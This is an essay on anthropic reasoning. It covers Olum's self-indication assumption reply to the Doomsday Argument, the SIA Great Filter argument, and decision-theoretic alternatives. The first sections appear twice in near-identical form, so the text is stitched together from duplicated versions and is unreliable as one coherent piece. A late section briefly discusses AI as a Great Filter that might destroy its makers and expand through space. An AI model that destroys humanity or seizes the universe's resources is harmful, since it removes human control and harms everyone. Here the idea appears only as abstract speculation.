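# Ken Olum's defence of the self-indication assumption and its use in estimating extinction risk

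## How did Ken Olum cancel the Doomsday Argument?

The Doomsday Argument uses probability to argue that humanity is likely to end sooner than we would otherwise think. It starts from your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births, which is roughly 60 billion. That rank would be ordinary if humanity died out fairly soon, but surprisingly early if humanity spread through the galaxy and trillions more people followed. Defenders of the argument conclude that your rank is evidence against that larger future. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised this reasoning in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989. The physicists J. Richard Gott and Holger Nielsen reached versions of it independently.

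Ken Olum, a physicist at Tufts University, thinks the Doomsday Argument takes account of your birth rank but not of the fact that you exist. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), he argued that you are more likely to exist at all if your species lasts a long time. On his account, this exactly cancels the evidence for early extinction from your birth rank, so the estimated risk of extinction is the same as it was before considering birth rank.

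### The doomsday shift

A prior probability is the credence you give a hypothesis before you consider some piece of evidence. Bayes's rule is to multiply each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, illustrates the doomsday reasoning with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You can't tell which is which, and you draw ball number 7 from the left urn. If the odds were even before the draw, the probability that the left urn is the one with ten balls is now 0.99999.

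To apply reasoning about drawn balls to people, the argument needs a premise that lets you treat yourself as a random draw. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this premise the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist in your reference class. The reference class is the set of observers from which you count yourself as drawn, for instance all humans or all intelligent beings. As Bostrom (2002) notes in *Anthropic Bias*, SSA doesn't require a real lottery of births. It only fixes certain conditional probabilities.

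Olum works with two possible histories. In the short one, S, there are 200 billion humans in total. In the long one, L, there are 200 trillion. Under SSA the probability of having any particular birth rank r is one divided by the total population, so your actual rank is a thousand times more probable under S than under L. Bayes's rule gives

$$P(S\mid r)=\frac{P(S)}{P(S)+\frac{1}{1000}P(L)}$$

If your prior for the short history was 5%, based on what you know about wars, asteroids and so on, the result is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 98%. The result depends heavily on the prior. Somebody who started at one in a million would end at about one in a thousand, which is a large increase but still a low probability.

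### The shift in the other direction

Olum's reply uses the self-indication assumption (SIA): you should reason as if you were a random member of all possible observers, not only the actual ones. A history with more people in it then has more places that you might have occupied. So before you consider your birth rank, you multiply the prior of each history a by its population:

$$P(a\mid \text{I exist})\propto N_a\,P(a)$$

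In the example this makes the short history look very improbable. The prior odds of 19 to 1 for the long history become 19,000 to 1, and the probability of the short one falls from 5% to about 0.005%. Then you learn your birth rank, and the doomsday factor of 1/N comes in as before:

$$P(a\mid r)\propto \frac{1}{N_a}\times N_a\times P(a)=P(a)$$

The probability of the short history climbs back to 5%.

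| Probability of the short history | Prior | After "I exist" | After learning birth rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 5% | 5% | 98% |
| SIA | 5% | 0.005% | 5% |

Writers use the name SIA in two ways, which causes some confusion. Bostrom, who coined it, means only the extra weighting by population, to be added to SSA. Later writers often mean the combination of SSA and this weighting. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, avoids the confusion by calling the combination "SSA+SIA".

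The philosopher Dennis Dieks made the first version of Olum's reply in 1992, though Ćirković reports that Dieks had strong reservations about SIA itself. Kopf, Krtouš and Page gave the first exact proof in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994), and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock found the cancellation again in 1999. Olum added a long argument that SIA is true, with answers to its critics.

Kopf and his co-authors best illustrate why the calculation comes out this way. In their example, two roads run north to south, a short one with a few houses and a long one with many. If you pick a house at random from both roads, it is probably on the long one. If you then learn that it is the seventh house from the north end, the odds become even, because each road has exactly one seventh house. In the same way, the short and the long human histories each contain one person with your birth rank, no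 matter how many people are born later.

The cancellation leaves you with the prior you started with. If you gave the short history a 50% chance, you still do afterwards, and nothing in the calculation makes extinction unlikely. Olum ends the paper by warning readers not to become unconcerned about real dangers. Kopf and colleagues distinguish the probability that a history contains N people from the probability that you find yourself in such a history. They show that the doomsday correction is unnecessary if you start from the first, though someone who starts from the second still needs it. I take ordinary risk estimates to be of the first kind. An astronomer who works out the chance of an asteroid strike, for example, does not first condition on the existence of some particular reader.

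## How did Ken Olum cancel the Doomsday Argument?

The Doomsday Argument is an argument from probability that humanity is likely to end sooner than we would otherwise think. It starts from your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births. Roughly 60 billion people have been born so far, so your rank is about 60 billion. That rank is ordinary if humanity dies out fairly soon. If humanity instead spreads through the galaxy and trillions more people follow, you are among the very first humans, which should surprise you. Defenders of the argument conclude that your early rank is evidence against a future with trillions more people. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised this reasoning in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989. The physicists J. Richard Gott and Holger Nielsen independently reached versions of it.

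Ken Olum, a physicist at Tufts University, thinks the Doomsday Argument leaves out the evidence that you exist and uses only your birth rank. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) argued that you are more likely to exist at all if your species lasts a long time. On this account, your existence exactly cancels the evidence for early extinction from your birth rank, so the estimated risk of extinction is the same as it was before anyone considered birth ranks.

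### The doomsday shift

A prior probability is the credence you give a hypothesis before you take some evidence into account. By Bayes's rule, you multiply each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescale so that the results add to one. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Ćirković illustrates the doomsday reasoning with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. Without knowing which is which, you draw a ball from the left urn, and it is number 7. If the odds were even before the draw, the probability that the left urn is the one with ten balls is now 0.99999.

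To apply reasoning about randomly drawn balls to people, the argument needs a premise that lets you treat yourself as a random draw. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this premise the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist in your reference class, which is the set of observers from which you count yourself as drawn, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The assumption only fixes certain conditional probabilities. It doesn't require belief in a real lottery of births, as Bostrom (2002) notes in *Anthropic Bias*.

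Olum works with two possible histories. In the short one, S, there are 200 billion humans in total. In the long one, L, there are 200 trillion. Under SSA the probability of having any particular birth rank r is one divided by the total population, so your actual rank is a thousand times more probable under S than under L. Bayes's rule gives

$$P(S\mid r)=\frac{P(S)}{P(S)+\frac{1}{1000}P(L)}$$

Suppose your prior for the short history was 5%, based on what you know about wars, asteroids and so on. The updated probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 98%. This depends heavily on the prior. Somebody who started at one in a million would end at about one in a thousand, which is a large increase but still a low probability.

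### The shift in the other direction

Olum's reply uses the self-indication assumption (SIA): you should reason as if you were a random member of all possible observers, not only the actual ones. A history with more people in it then has more places that you might have occupied. So before you consider your birth rank, you multiply the prior of each history a by its population:

$$P(a\mid \text{I exist})\propto N_a\,P(a)$$

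In the example this makes the short history look very improbable. The prior odds of 19 to 1 for the long history become 19,000 to 1, and the probability of the short one falls from 5% to about 0.005%. Then you learn your birth rank, and the doomsday factor of 1/N comes in as before:

$$P(a\mid r)\propto \frac{1}{N_a}\times N_a\times P(a)=P(a)$$

The probability of the short history climbs back to 5%.

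| Probability of the short history | Prior | After "I exist" | After learning birth rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 5% | 5% | 98% |
| SIA | 5% | 0.005% | 5% |

Writers use the name SIA in two ways. Bostrom, who coined it, means only the extra weighting by population, to be added to SSA. Later writers often mean the two combined. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, avoids this confusion by calling the combination "SSA+SIA".

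The philosopher Dennis Dieks made the first version of Olum's reply in 1992, though Ćirković reports that Dieks had strong reservations about SIA. Kopf, Krtouš and Page gave the first exact proof in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994), and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock found the cancellation again in 1999. Olum added a long argument that SIA is true, with answers to its critics.

The 1994 proof comes with an analogy of two roads running north to south, a short one with a few houses and a long one with many. If you pick a house at random from all the houses, it is probably on the long road. If you then learn that your house is the seventh from the north end, the two roads become equally likely, because each has exactly one seventh house. In the same way, the short and the long human histories each contain one person with your birth rank, however many people are born later in the long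 one.

The cancellation leaves your prior unchanged. If you gave the short history a 50% chance before, you still do afterwards, so the calculation does not make extinction unlikely. Olum ends by warning readers not to become unconcerned about the real dangers. Kopf and colleagues claim only that you can do without the Doomsday Argument if your prior is the probability that a history contains N people, whether or not you are one of them. They do not claim to have proved the argument wrong. If your prior is already the probability that you live in such a history, the doomsday correction still applies. Ordinary risk estimates seem to need no correction, because an astronomer who works out the chance of an asteroid strike, for example, does not begin by assuming that a particular reader exists.

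Neal gives the general rule behind the two roads. Let D be the set of observers who have exactly your evidence. Under SIA,

$$P(a\mid D)\propto |D|_a\,P(a)$$

so you weight each hypothesis by how many observers with your evidence it contains. The size of the reference class appears once on top, from the weighting by population, and once underneath, from the random draw, and so it drops out. This is a real advantage. Olum imagines that God flips a coin and creates either ten humans, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. You are one of the humans. Under SSA, your credence about the coin depends on whether chimpanzees belong in your reference class, even though you know perfectly well that you are not one. Under SIA the answer is one half either way.

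Neal's rule also shows that the cancellation is limited to hypotheses about how long humanity lasts, which contain equally many people in our position. Hypotheses about how many planets ever reach our stage contain different numbers of such people, so SIA does change their probabilities. Katja Grace later used this effect to draw a gloomy conclusion from SIA.

### Possible people and actual people

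Everything so far depends on multiplying by population. Olum defends this step with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God flips a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You find that your room number is ten or lower. Leslie and Bostrom hold that you should start with a probability of one half for heads and raise it to 0.99 when you see the low number. Olum holds that you should start with a probability of 0.99 for tails, because most of the possible people are in the tails case, and that the low number brings you back to one half. If God had created both groups, all three would agree on one half. They disagree only about whether merely possible people count in the same way as actual ones.

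Olum replaces God with an experimenter who has a large pool of volunteers in separate waiting rooms. In the random protocol, the experimenter flips a coin and picks volunteers at random, ten for heads or a thousand for tails. Being picked is then good evidence for tails, and finding that you have a low room number cancels that evidence. In the guaranteed protocol, the experimenter has promised that you will take part however the coin lands, and fills the other nine or 999 places with other people. Being picked gives you no evidence about the coin, so a low room number makes heads 99% likely. Nobody disputes either calculation. The question is which protocol resembles coming into existence.

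Olum's main argument for the random protocol is symmetry. Everyone in God's rooms can reason in the same way, whereas in the guaranteed protocol most of the thousand people never received the promise you did. To apply the guaranteed protocol to your own birth, you would have to believe that God was bound to create you in particular, but not most of the others. Leslie had already objected, in a passage that Kopf and colleagues quote, that it is wrong to treat ourselves as "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied". That objection has some force, since the volunteers exist before the lottery and possible people do not, but it does not explain why your existence should be guaranteed. Olum also presents a case that is awkward for Leslie's side. Suppose that tails creates ten billion people and heads creates fewer. On Leslie's and Bostrom's analysis, your initial credence in heads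 is one half whether heads creates a billion people or only one, but it drops to zero if heads creates nobody.

The newest defence of the doomsday factor comes from Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They split your evidence into the fact that somebody with all your characteristics exists and the fact that you are that person out of everyone who exists. If the characteristics include your birth rank, the first part is equally probable in every history long enough to reach that rank, and the second part contributes a factor of 1/N. They grant that a factor of N would appear if you left birth rank out of the description, but learning the rank would then remove it, leaving the 1/N from the second part. They therefore have one factor of N and two of 1/N, whereas Olum has one of each.

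They compare the procedure to a simulation that, whenever it produces any beings at all, picks one at random and reports its details. Because somebody is always drawn from an inhabited world, a small world and a large world each yield exactly one report. Olum would presumably ask why a world with a thousand times as many inhabitants should not yield a thousand times as many reports. They accept that if a catastrophe left one woman as the last human alive, she should count this as evidence that few people had lived before her, although they add that her historical knowledge would normally outweigh the effect.

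Other consequences of SSA without SIA are harder to accept, including one Olum takes from Bostrom's work. In this example, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage but not kill everyone. Humanity resolves to colonise space on a vast scale only if the star explodes. Doomsday reasoning then makes the explosion improbable, because it would place us among the first tiny fraction of humans. The reasoning applies even if the star exploded, or failed to, years ago and the light hasn't reached us yet. Bostrom answers that such probabilities are credences and not physical chances, so they don't imply any strange influence on the star. That is true, but it doesn't make the credence itself any less odd.

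### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA concerns cases where we don't know our birth rank. In his example, physicists have narrowed the theory of everything down to two candidates. One implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physical evidence is evenly balanced, and a cheap experiment would settle the matter. A philosopher says the experiment is unnecessary because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely. Under SIA, the philosopher is right if the two theories really were equally likely to begin with. We don't know our rank among all observers in the cosmos, so there is no doomsday factor to offset SIA's weighting towards the theory with more observers.

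(Bradley Monton disputes this last step. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, argues that the Doomsday Argument works even for someone with no idea of their birth rank, and that this supports the SIA reply to it.)

Olum is willing to accept the conclusion. If a single agreed theory contained both small universes and universes a trillion times larger, you should expect to be in a large one, and Olum sees no reason to treat two rival theories differently. But he also offers a way to avoid the conclusion. If a stranger promises you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse, and you will also refuse if the promise is ten million dollars, so your trust must shrink at least as fast as the promised sum grows. Similarly, perhaps a theory with a very large universe should have a prior that is lower in proportion to its size. This penalty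 would then offset the weighting by population, and the size of the universe would not favour either theory.

This way out is dangerous for Olum's own result. Apply the same penalty to human history, dividing the prior of each history by its population:

$$P(a\mid r)\propto \frac{1}{N_a}\times N_a\times \frac{P(a)}{N_a}=\frac{P(a)}{N_a}$$

This brings back the Doomsday Argument, and the probability of a short history, which began at 5%, goes back up to 98%. Olum can reply that the penalty was for large universes, and that a long human history fits into the same universe as a short one. That reply preserves the cancellation, but the presumptuous philosopher objection returns in a slightly different case.

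Bostrom and Ćirković's reply to Olum in the same journal, *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, describes a case where a penalty on size doesn't help. Two new theories agree about the size of the cosmos, but observers are a trillion times denser under one of them, so the philosopher is as confident as before. The physicists run an experiment that has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, and it favours the theory with fewer observers. The philosopher loses ten thousand dollars on a bet, still gives that theory odds of only one in a million, and bets again. To stop this, Olum would have to penalise the number of observers directly, but Bostrom and Ćirković point out that such a penalty cancels SIA and leaves everyone "back to square one".

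Olum could try penalising only fundamental theories, while letting coin tosses and asteroid strikes keep their ordinary chances. That would protect the cancellation for most extinction risks, but it would need a justification, and Bostrom and Ćirković doubt that even the penalty on size has one. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, counts against extra assumptions, not extra matter, and cosmologists are willing to believe in an enormous universe. Accepting the philosopher's conclusion, as some defenders of SIA have, seems the more stable of Olum's options. Neal, who reaches the same results by a different method, thinks the philosopher is right when the theories differ in the density of observers, but that no clear conclusion follows when they differ in the size of the universe. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a paper in the journal *Synthese*,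 adds that nobody should be completely certain of SIA, so a sensible believer would still pay attention to the experiment.

Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA, which they call "a blind alley", but they do not accept the Doomsday Argument either. In their view, SSA is correct only in special cases, because it ignores some of what you know about your situation, such as which moment of your life it is. Once you take that into account, your reference class can change with what you know at the time. The doomsday conclusion then depends on particular choices of reference class, which you don't have to make.

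Neal objects to this freedom because a choice of reference class has no connection to any belief about the world, and so should not affect what we believe about extinction. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* contains a more pointed argument against rejecting SIA while still hoping to escape the doomsday shift. Someone who does not yet know their birth rank might think a short and a long history equally likely. A late rank would prove that the history is long. If an early rank were no evidence either way, learning their rank could raise their confidence in the long history but never lower it. But if they can see in advance that their confidence will rise on average, it should be higher already.

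## Does the self-indication assumption imply that a Great Filter lies ahead?

Olum's cancellation does not extend to hypotheses about how many planets reach our stage. In her 2010 honours thesis, Katja Grace applied SIA to such hypotheses to find out what the absence of visible aliens implies about our future. She found that SIA favours a universe in which many civilisations reach our stage and almost none goes on to spread through space, which is bad news for our future. This argument is called the SIA doomsday argument, and it is separate from the Doomsday Argument that Olum answered.

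### The Great Filter

The argument builds on an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Life on Earth tends to spread wherever it can, and in *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) expects the same of any civilisation that can travel between the stars. Even if only a few of its members left home, he expects that their descendants would in time visibly rearrange whole galaxies. Yet astronomers can explain what they see with lifeless physical processes. The observable universe contains about a billion trillion stars, and apparently none of them has produced such an expansion. So something makes it very unlikely that a lifeless planet gives rise to a civilisation that expands through space. Hanson calls this the Great Filter.

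Hanson lists nine steps from a suitable star system to the colonisation of space, including the first self-copying molecules, complex cells, tool-using animals and our present stage. At least one step must be far harder than it looks. If the hard step was, for example, the origin of life, we have already been lucky and may still be able to colonise space. But if every step up to ours was easy, the last one must be almost impossible. Hanson therefore thinks evidence of extraterrestrial life would probably be bad news.

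We can't easily tell from Earth's history which steps were difficult. Hanson imagines that you have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and that the locks normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost certainly fail, but in the rare cases where you succeed, the last two locks take about 0.24 hours each on average, even though one is ten times harder than the other. Life may likewise have appeared early on Earth even if it hardly ever appears elsewhere, because only planets where it appeared early enough have observers.

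### Three planets and three stages

Grace's original model has three planets and three stages of development, and we are at the middle stage. In every version, one planet reaches the last stage, and the other two get stuck before the first stage, between the first stage and ours, or just after ours, depending on the version.

| Where the filter lies | Planets reaching each stage | Prior | After "I exist" | After learning our stage |
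|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Between the first stage and ours | 3, 1, 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| After our stage | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The last three columns give relative odds. Under SIA you multiply each prior by the total population, which gives 3:5:7. Then you learn that you are at the middle stage, and multiply by the fraction of observers who are there, which is 1/3, 1/5 or 3/7. The totals cancel, as they did for Olum, which leaves the number of observers at our stage, so the odds become 1:1:3. The probability that the filter is ahead rises from one third to 60%. With a realistic number of planets instead of three, it would be close to 100%.

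SSA alone, with all these observers in the reference class, would raise the probability of a late filter to about 45%. Adding SIA raises it further in this model, whereas in Olum's example SIA cancels the effect of SSA.

A version with two factors shows how strong the effect can be. It comes from Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, which Mark Xu based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. Let d be the chance that a given star produces a civilisation at our stage, and e the chance that such a civilisation expands. Suppose the empty sky tells us that d × e is about 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose also that you have no idea of the size of d, so you spread your credence evenly over the ten factors of ten between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1. The top one, from 0.1 to 1, starts with 10%. Under SIA you multiply by d, because the number of civilisations like ours is proportional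 to it:

$$P(d\mid \text{we exist})\propto d\times\frac{1}{d}=\text{constant}$$

Every value of d between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 is now equally likely, so the range from 0.1 to 1 has 90% of the probability. In that range, e is below one in a billion.

Under SIA, even a very confident optimist would have to conclude that a large filter probably lies ahead. In a thesis passage that Xu quotes, Grace considers someone who thinks there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that half the filter is in our future, and who otherwise expects a future filter of a factor of ten at most. A filter that stops a billion trillion stars is a factor of 10²¹, and half of it, in orders of magnitude, is a factor of about 30 billion. SIA therefore favours the late-filter hypothesis by at least three billion to one, which is more than enough to overcome the prior.

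*Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raises a natural objection. You know which planet you are on, and no other planet within view has Earth's exact geography and history, so every hypothesis under which you exist seems to contain just one of you, however many aliens there are. The post's author withdrew the objection after considering an example with four planets. If an early filter leaves life on only one of them, the chance that it is Earth is one in four. If the filter is late, all four have life, including Earth. The objection had assumed that Earth was inhabited under both hypotheses, but SIA treats the fact that Earth is inhabited as part of the evidence.

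### Do other principles agree?

In *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) compared SIA with SSA and with Neal's full non-indexical conditioning. Under Neal's method, you ask how probable it is that a world contains anyone with exactly your memories and experiences. The more people there are in roughly your situation, the more likely it is that one of them matches you exactly, so the method usually favours the same worlds as SIA. This no longer holds in a universe large enough to make an exact match practically certain.

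Grace found that SIA and full non-indexical conditioning reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction. SSA usually does too, but the result depends on the reference class. If the class includes future people who have survived the coming dangers, SSA favours a filter between us and them, which is much the same as the ordinary Doomsday Argument. SSA has little bearing on filters outside the range of the class. If the class also includes creatures at earlier stages, SSA favours smaller filters between them and us. If the class contains only observers at our own stage, neither shift occurs, because we are typical of that class wherever the filter is.

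The thesis concludes that we should expect a greater risk of extinction as long as one of the three principles is correct. This conclusion is too strong for someone who accepts SSA with a narrow reference class.

### Armstrong's objections

Stuart Armstrong first accepted Grace's argument, but later in 2010 he published two objections, one of them about time. A civilisation that arose two thousand years after its galaxy formed would have no reason to find an empty sky suspicious, whereas one that arose after a trillion years would have overwhelming evidence of a filter. We know roughly how old our galaxy is, so SIA should count only civilisations that reach our level at about the present time. It might then favour a universe where life starts slowly everywhere, nothing stops it, and the galaxy is now full of civilisations like ours that have not yet had time to expand.

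Grace replied that the shift is the same if early-filter and late-filter worlds keep the same proportions over time. If many civilisations have reached our level in the past and none has expanded, the filter is unlikely to have vanished just before we reach it. Armstrong's slow start is possible, but it requires civilisations to become common everywhere within a very short part of cosmic history.

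Armstrong also objected that the answer depends on the priors. In an example with four worlds, two have early filters and two have late ones. In each pair, one world contains twice as many civilisations at our stage as the other.

| World | Prior | Weight under SIA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter, small | 1/30 | 1 | 1/41 |
| Early filter, large | 2/30 | 2 | 4/41 |
| Late filter, small | 18/30 | 1 | 18/41 |
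| Late filter, large | 9/30 | 2 | 18/41 |

The probability of a late filter falls from 90% to about 88%, so under SIA our prospects look slightly better. Grace answered that the same trick would neutralise ordinary evidence. Suppose one urn contains only odd-numbered balls and another contains both odd and even. If somebody draws ball 17 from one of them, that is normally evidence for the odd urn, but not if you stipulate that twice as many balls are drawn whenever the mixed urn is used.

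Armstrong's arithmetic is right, but his example leaves out part of the argument. If the sky is empty in a universe of a given size, then the more civilisations reach our stage, the smaller the share of them that can expand. Armstrong's early-filter and late-filter worlds contain the same number of civilisations at our stage, so SIA barely changes their relative probabilities. Armstrong expected a careful analysis to find that SIA raises the risk slightly.

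### Survival, speed and a search of the sky

Olson and Ord (2022), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, later built a model that includes time. Civilisations at our stage appear at random places at a rate γ. A fraction q of them eventually expand in all directions at a speed v, and no newcomers can arise in the space they fill. The number of civilisations that appear in empty space at the present time is then proportional to

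$$\gamma\,e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}$$

where s is a constant that depends on the history of planet formation. Nobody knows γ to within dozens of orders of magnitude, so Olson and Ord give each order of magnitude equal weight, which means a prior proportional to 1/γ. Adding up over all values gives

$$\int_0^\infty \gamma\,e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}\,\frac{1}{\gamma}\,d\gamma=\frac{1}{q v^3 s}$$

So you divide your prior for q by q, and your prior for v by v³. If you began by thinking every value of q between 1% and 100% equally likely, your median estimate would fall from about 50% to 10%. This is gloomy but much milder than near-certain failure, because this prior excludes values of q below 1%. SIA makes survival look hopeless only if your prior allowed for the possibility that almost no civilisation expands.

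The constant s cancels when you compare values of q, so the date at which we arrived makes no difference. This partly answers Armstrong's point about timing. But it does not rule out the slow start, because Olson and Ord use a single fixed history of planet formation. A slow start would make s small, and by the same formula SIA would favour it too.

The shift is very large for travel speed. If you initially think the fastest practical speed is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of the speed of light, SIA makes you 99.9% confident of the slower one, because slow expansion leaves far more room for civilisations like ours. If a survey of the sky would have detected 30% of the expanding civilisations in view but finds none, your confidence in the slower speed drops to about 73%. If the survey would have detected all of them and still finds none, your confidence returns to 50%.

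Surveys for expanding civilisations do not restore the estimate of survival, because they tell us about γ × q, the rate at which such civilisations appear. They cannot show whether expanding civilisations are rare because few civilisations arise or because few of those that arise expand. Olson and Ord also show that if q is a product of several independent chances, SIA lowers the estimate of each in the same way. This makes every independent risk that all civilisations at our stage must face look worse.

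### How common are expanding civilisations?

In 2019 Lukas Finnveden estimated how common expanding civilisations must be if SIA is true. In the model, a civilisation travelling at 80% of the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way by now from any of about 17 million billion Earth-like planets. SIA favours higher frequencies of life, up to the point where it becomes surprising that no civilisation has arrived. The median result is one expanding civilisation per 26 million billion planets. On average, other civilisations would already have taken 95% of the space that our descendants could reach.

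For the estimate, Finnveden assumed that intergalactic travel is possible and that at least one in 10,000 civilisations like ours expands. Finnveden set aside lower chances because we can do little to affect the distant future if expansion is nearly impossible. That is reasonable for choosing priorities, but we cannot use the estimate to judge how likely a severe late filter is.

Tristan Cook's model, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, adds uncertainty about the number of hard evolutionary steps and about which stars can support advanced life. Under SIA, Cook agrees with Finnveden that we are almost certain to have expanding neighbours, and finds the same downward shift in the chance of survival as Olson and Ord. In one world that fits our observations especially well, about 2.5% of civilisations like ours expand. Under SSA, with a reference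 class of observers in civilisations that have not expanded, Cook instead finds a probability of about 85% that we are alone in the observable universe, though this depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived red dwarf stars are habitable. Cook's prior for the chance of expanding goes no lower than 1%, so it too leaves out the worst cases.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, draw no special conclusion from the fact that we exist. Their calculation includes the full scientific uncertainty about each step, and they find that we were never very unlikely to be alone. In that case, the absence of any sign of other civilisations gives little reason for pessimism about our survival.

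A simple example shows how much SIA affects the answer. Suppose you give a 70% chance to intelligent life being rare, 20% to its being common and visible, 5% to its being common but hidden, and 5% to its being common but always destroying itself. An empty sky rules out the visible civilisations. Without SIA, the probability of universal self-destruction rises only from 5% to 6.25%, and rarity is still by far the most likely explanation. With SIA, rarity is nearly eliminated, and hidden civilisations and self-destruction are left at about 50% each.

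### Simulated observers

Xu and Shulman object that SIA, followed consistently, no longer supports a late filter. Grace's argument assumes that observers who seem to be at our stage exist only in civilisations that have not yet expanded. But a civilisation that had spread across galaxies could simulate enormous numbers of people like us. If these simulations contained a trillion times as many observers per galaxy as a universe of short-lived civilisations, SIA would favour them by a trillion to one. A modest doubt about whether simulated people could be conscious would not offset odds that large. Xu and Shulman conclude that under SIA we are almost certainly in a simulation, and that SIA has no strong implication about filters in the unsimulated world. They do not endorse SIA themselves.

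Cook's equations support the objection. If each expanding civilisation runs a fixed number of simulations of its own past, the number of observers like us is multiplied by an extra factor of q. This cancels the division by q in Olson and Ord's result, so the estimate of survival returns to the prior.

The simulation objection removes the conclusion that civilisations in general face a late filter, but our own chance of expanding may still be poor. If we assume that we are not in a simulation, the simulated observers become irrelevant and the argument again implies a late filter. If we are in one, it will probably stop before we fill its galaxies, because simulating a young civilisation takes far less computation than simulating an expanding one.

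### What could the filter be?

A late filter need not be extinction. Civilisations might survive for millions of years on their home planets because interstellar travel is too difficult, or because something stops them from leaving. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture (2026)*, for instance, uses SIA and the empty sky to tacitly support the idea of a destructive "infection" that suppresses observers. Hanson's reasons for expecting colonisation count against every civilisation choosing to stay at home, since a few dissenters would be enough, but they do not show that the journey is feasible. SIA by itself only lowers the chance of expanding, and how much this raises the risk of extinction depends on how plausible you found the alternatives beforehand.

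The filter also has to be extremely reliable. Sandberg and colleagues point out that even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, this would hardly help to explain the empty sky. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are therefore poor candidates, because some civilisations would escape them by luck. Shulman infers that any precaution most civilisations would think of has presumably failed already.

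Artificial intelligence is a popular candidate for the Great Filter. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that civilisations may develop AI before they have settled more than one planet, and that it may then destroy them. But an AI capable of this might go on to expand through space itself. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", credits Hanson with the point that such an AI should be visible. A galaxy rebuilt by an AI would be as noticeable as one rebuilt by the civilisation it had killed. AI can therefore explain why we see no signs of other civilisations only if it usually destroys its makers and then stays put or breaks down.

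One could resist this by supposing that AIs expand at almost the speed of light, so that nobody sees them coming. But if they were common as well as fast, they would have filled most of the universe by now, and few civilisations would still be appearing in empty regions as late as ours. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter (2026)* argues instead that a civilisation with advanced AI and automated industry would probably send out at least some quiet probes or archives, which we might not notice. An AI could therefore spread undetected, but only if it left most of the available resources unused.

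In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace argues that SIA makes an expanding AI much less likely than it would otherwise seem, whether it is friendly or not. If an AI from Earth were about to take over the reachable universe, our planet would be about to pass the whole filter, so all of the filter's difficulty would have to lie behind us. SIA counts heavily against that. Grace therefore advises giving relatively more attention to risks that could stop a civilisation without leaving visible traces.

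This advice does not cover an AI that destroys humanity but does not expand. It also depends on ignoring simulations, since an expanding AI could create more observers like us than it displaces. Finally, it relies on the same enormous weighting that made Bostrom's philosopher sure of the answer before the experiment. Someone who followed it strictly would stay confident that no AI was about to expand, even if engineers had strong evidence that one was.

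## Can we decide what to do about extinction without anthropic probabilities?

SSA makes a short human history look far more likely, while SIA undoes that shift but may imply that a Great Filter lies ahead of us. Philosophers disagree about which assumption to use, which matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) proposes using neither. The proposed method, anthropic decision theory (ADT), replaces the question "what is the probability?" with "what should be done?"

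One reason for the change is that choosing between SSA and SIA would not settle what to do. If identical copies of you face the same choice, you also have to decide whether to take their choices into account. You count only the effects of your own act if you follow causal decision theory, but you also count the evidence it gives about other people's acts if you follow evidential decision theory. Someone who combines SSA with evidential decision theory generally behaves like someone who combines SIA with causal decision theory, so we can't tell from their behaviour which assumption they hold.

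### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

Armstrong develops the method using the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they then erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She never knows which day it is. Under SSA, she should give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, since she knew all along that she would wake. Under SIA, she should give it 1/3, since only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

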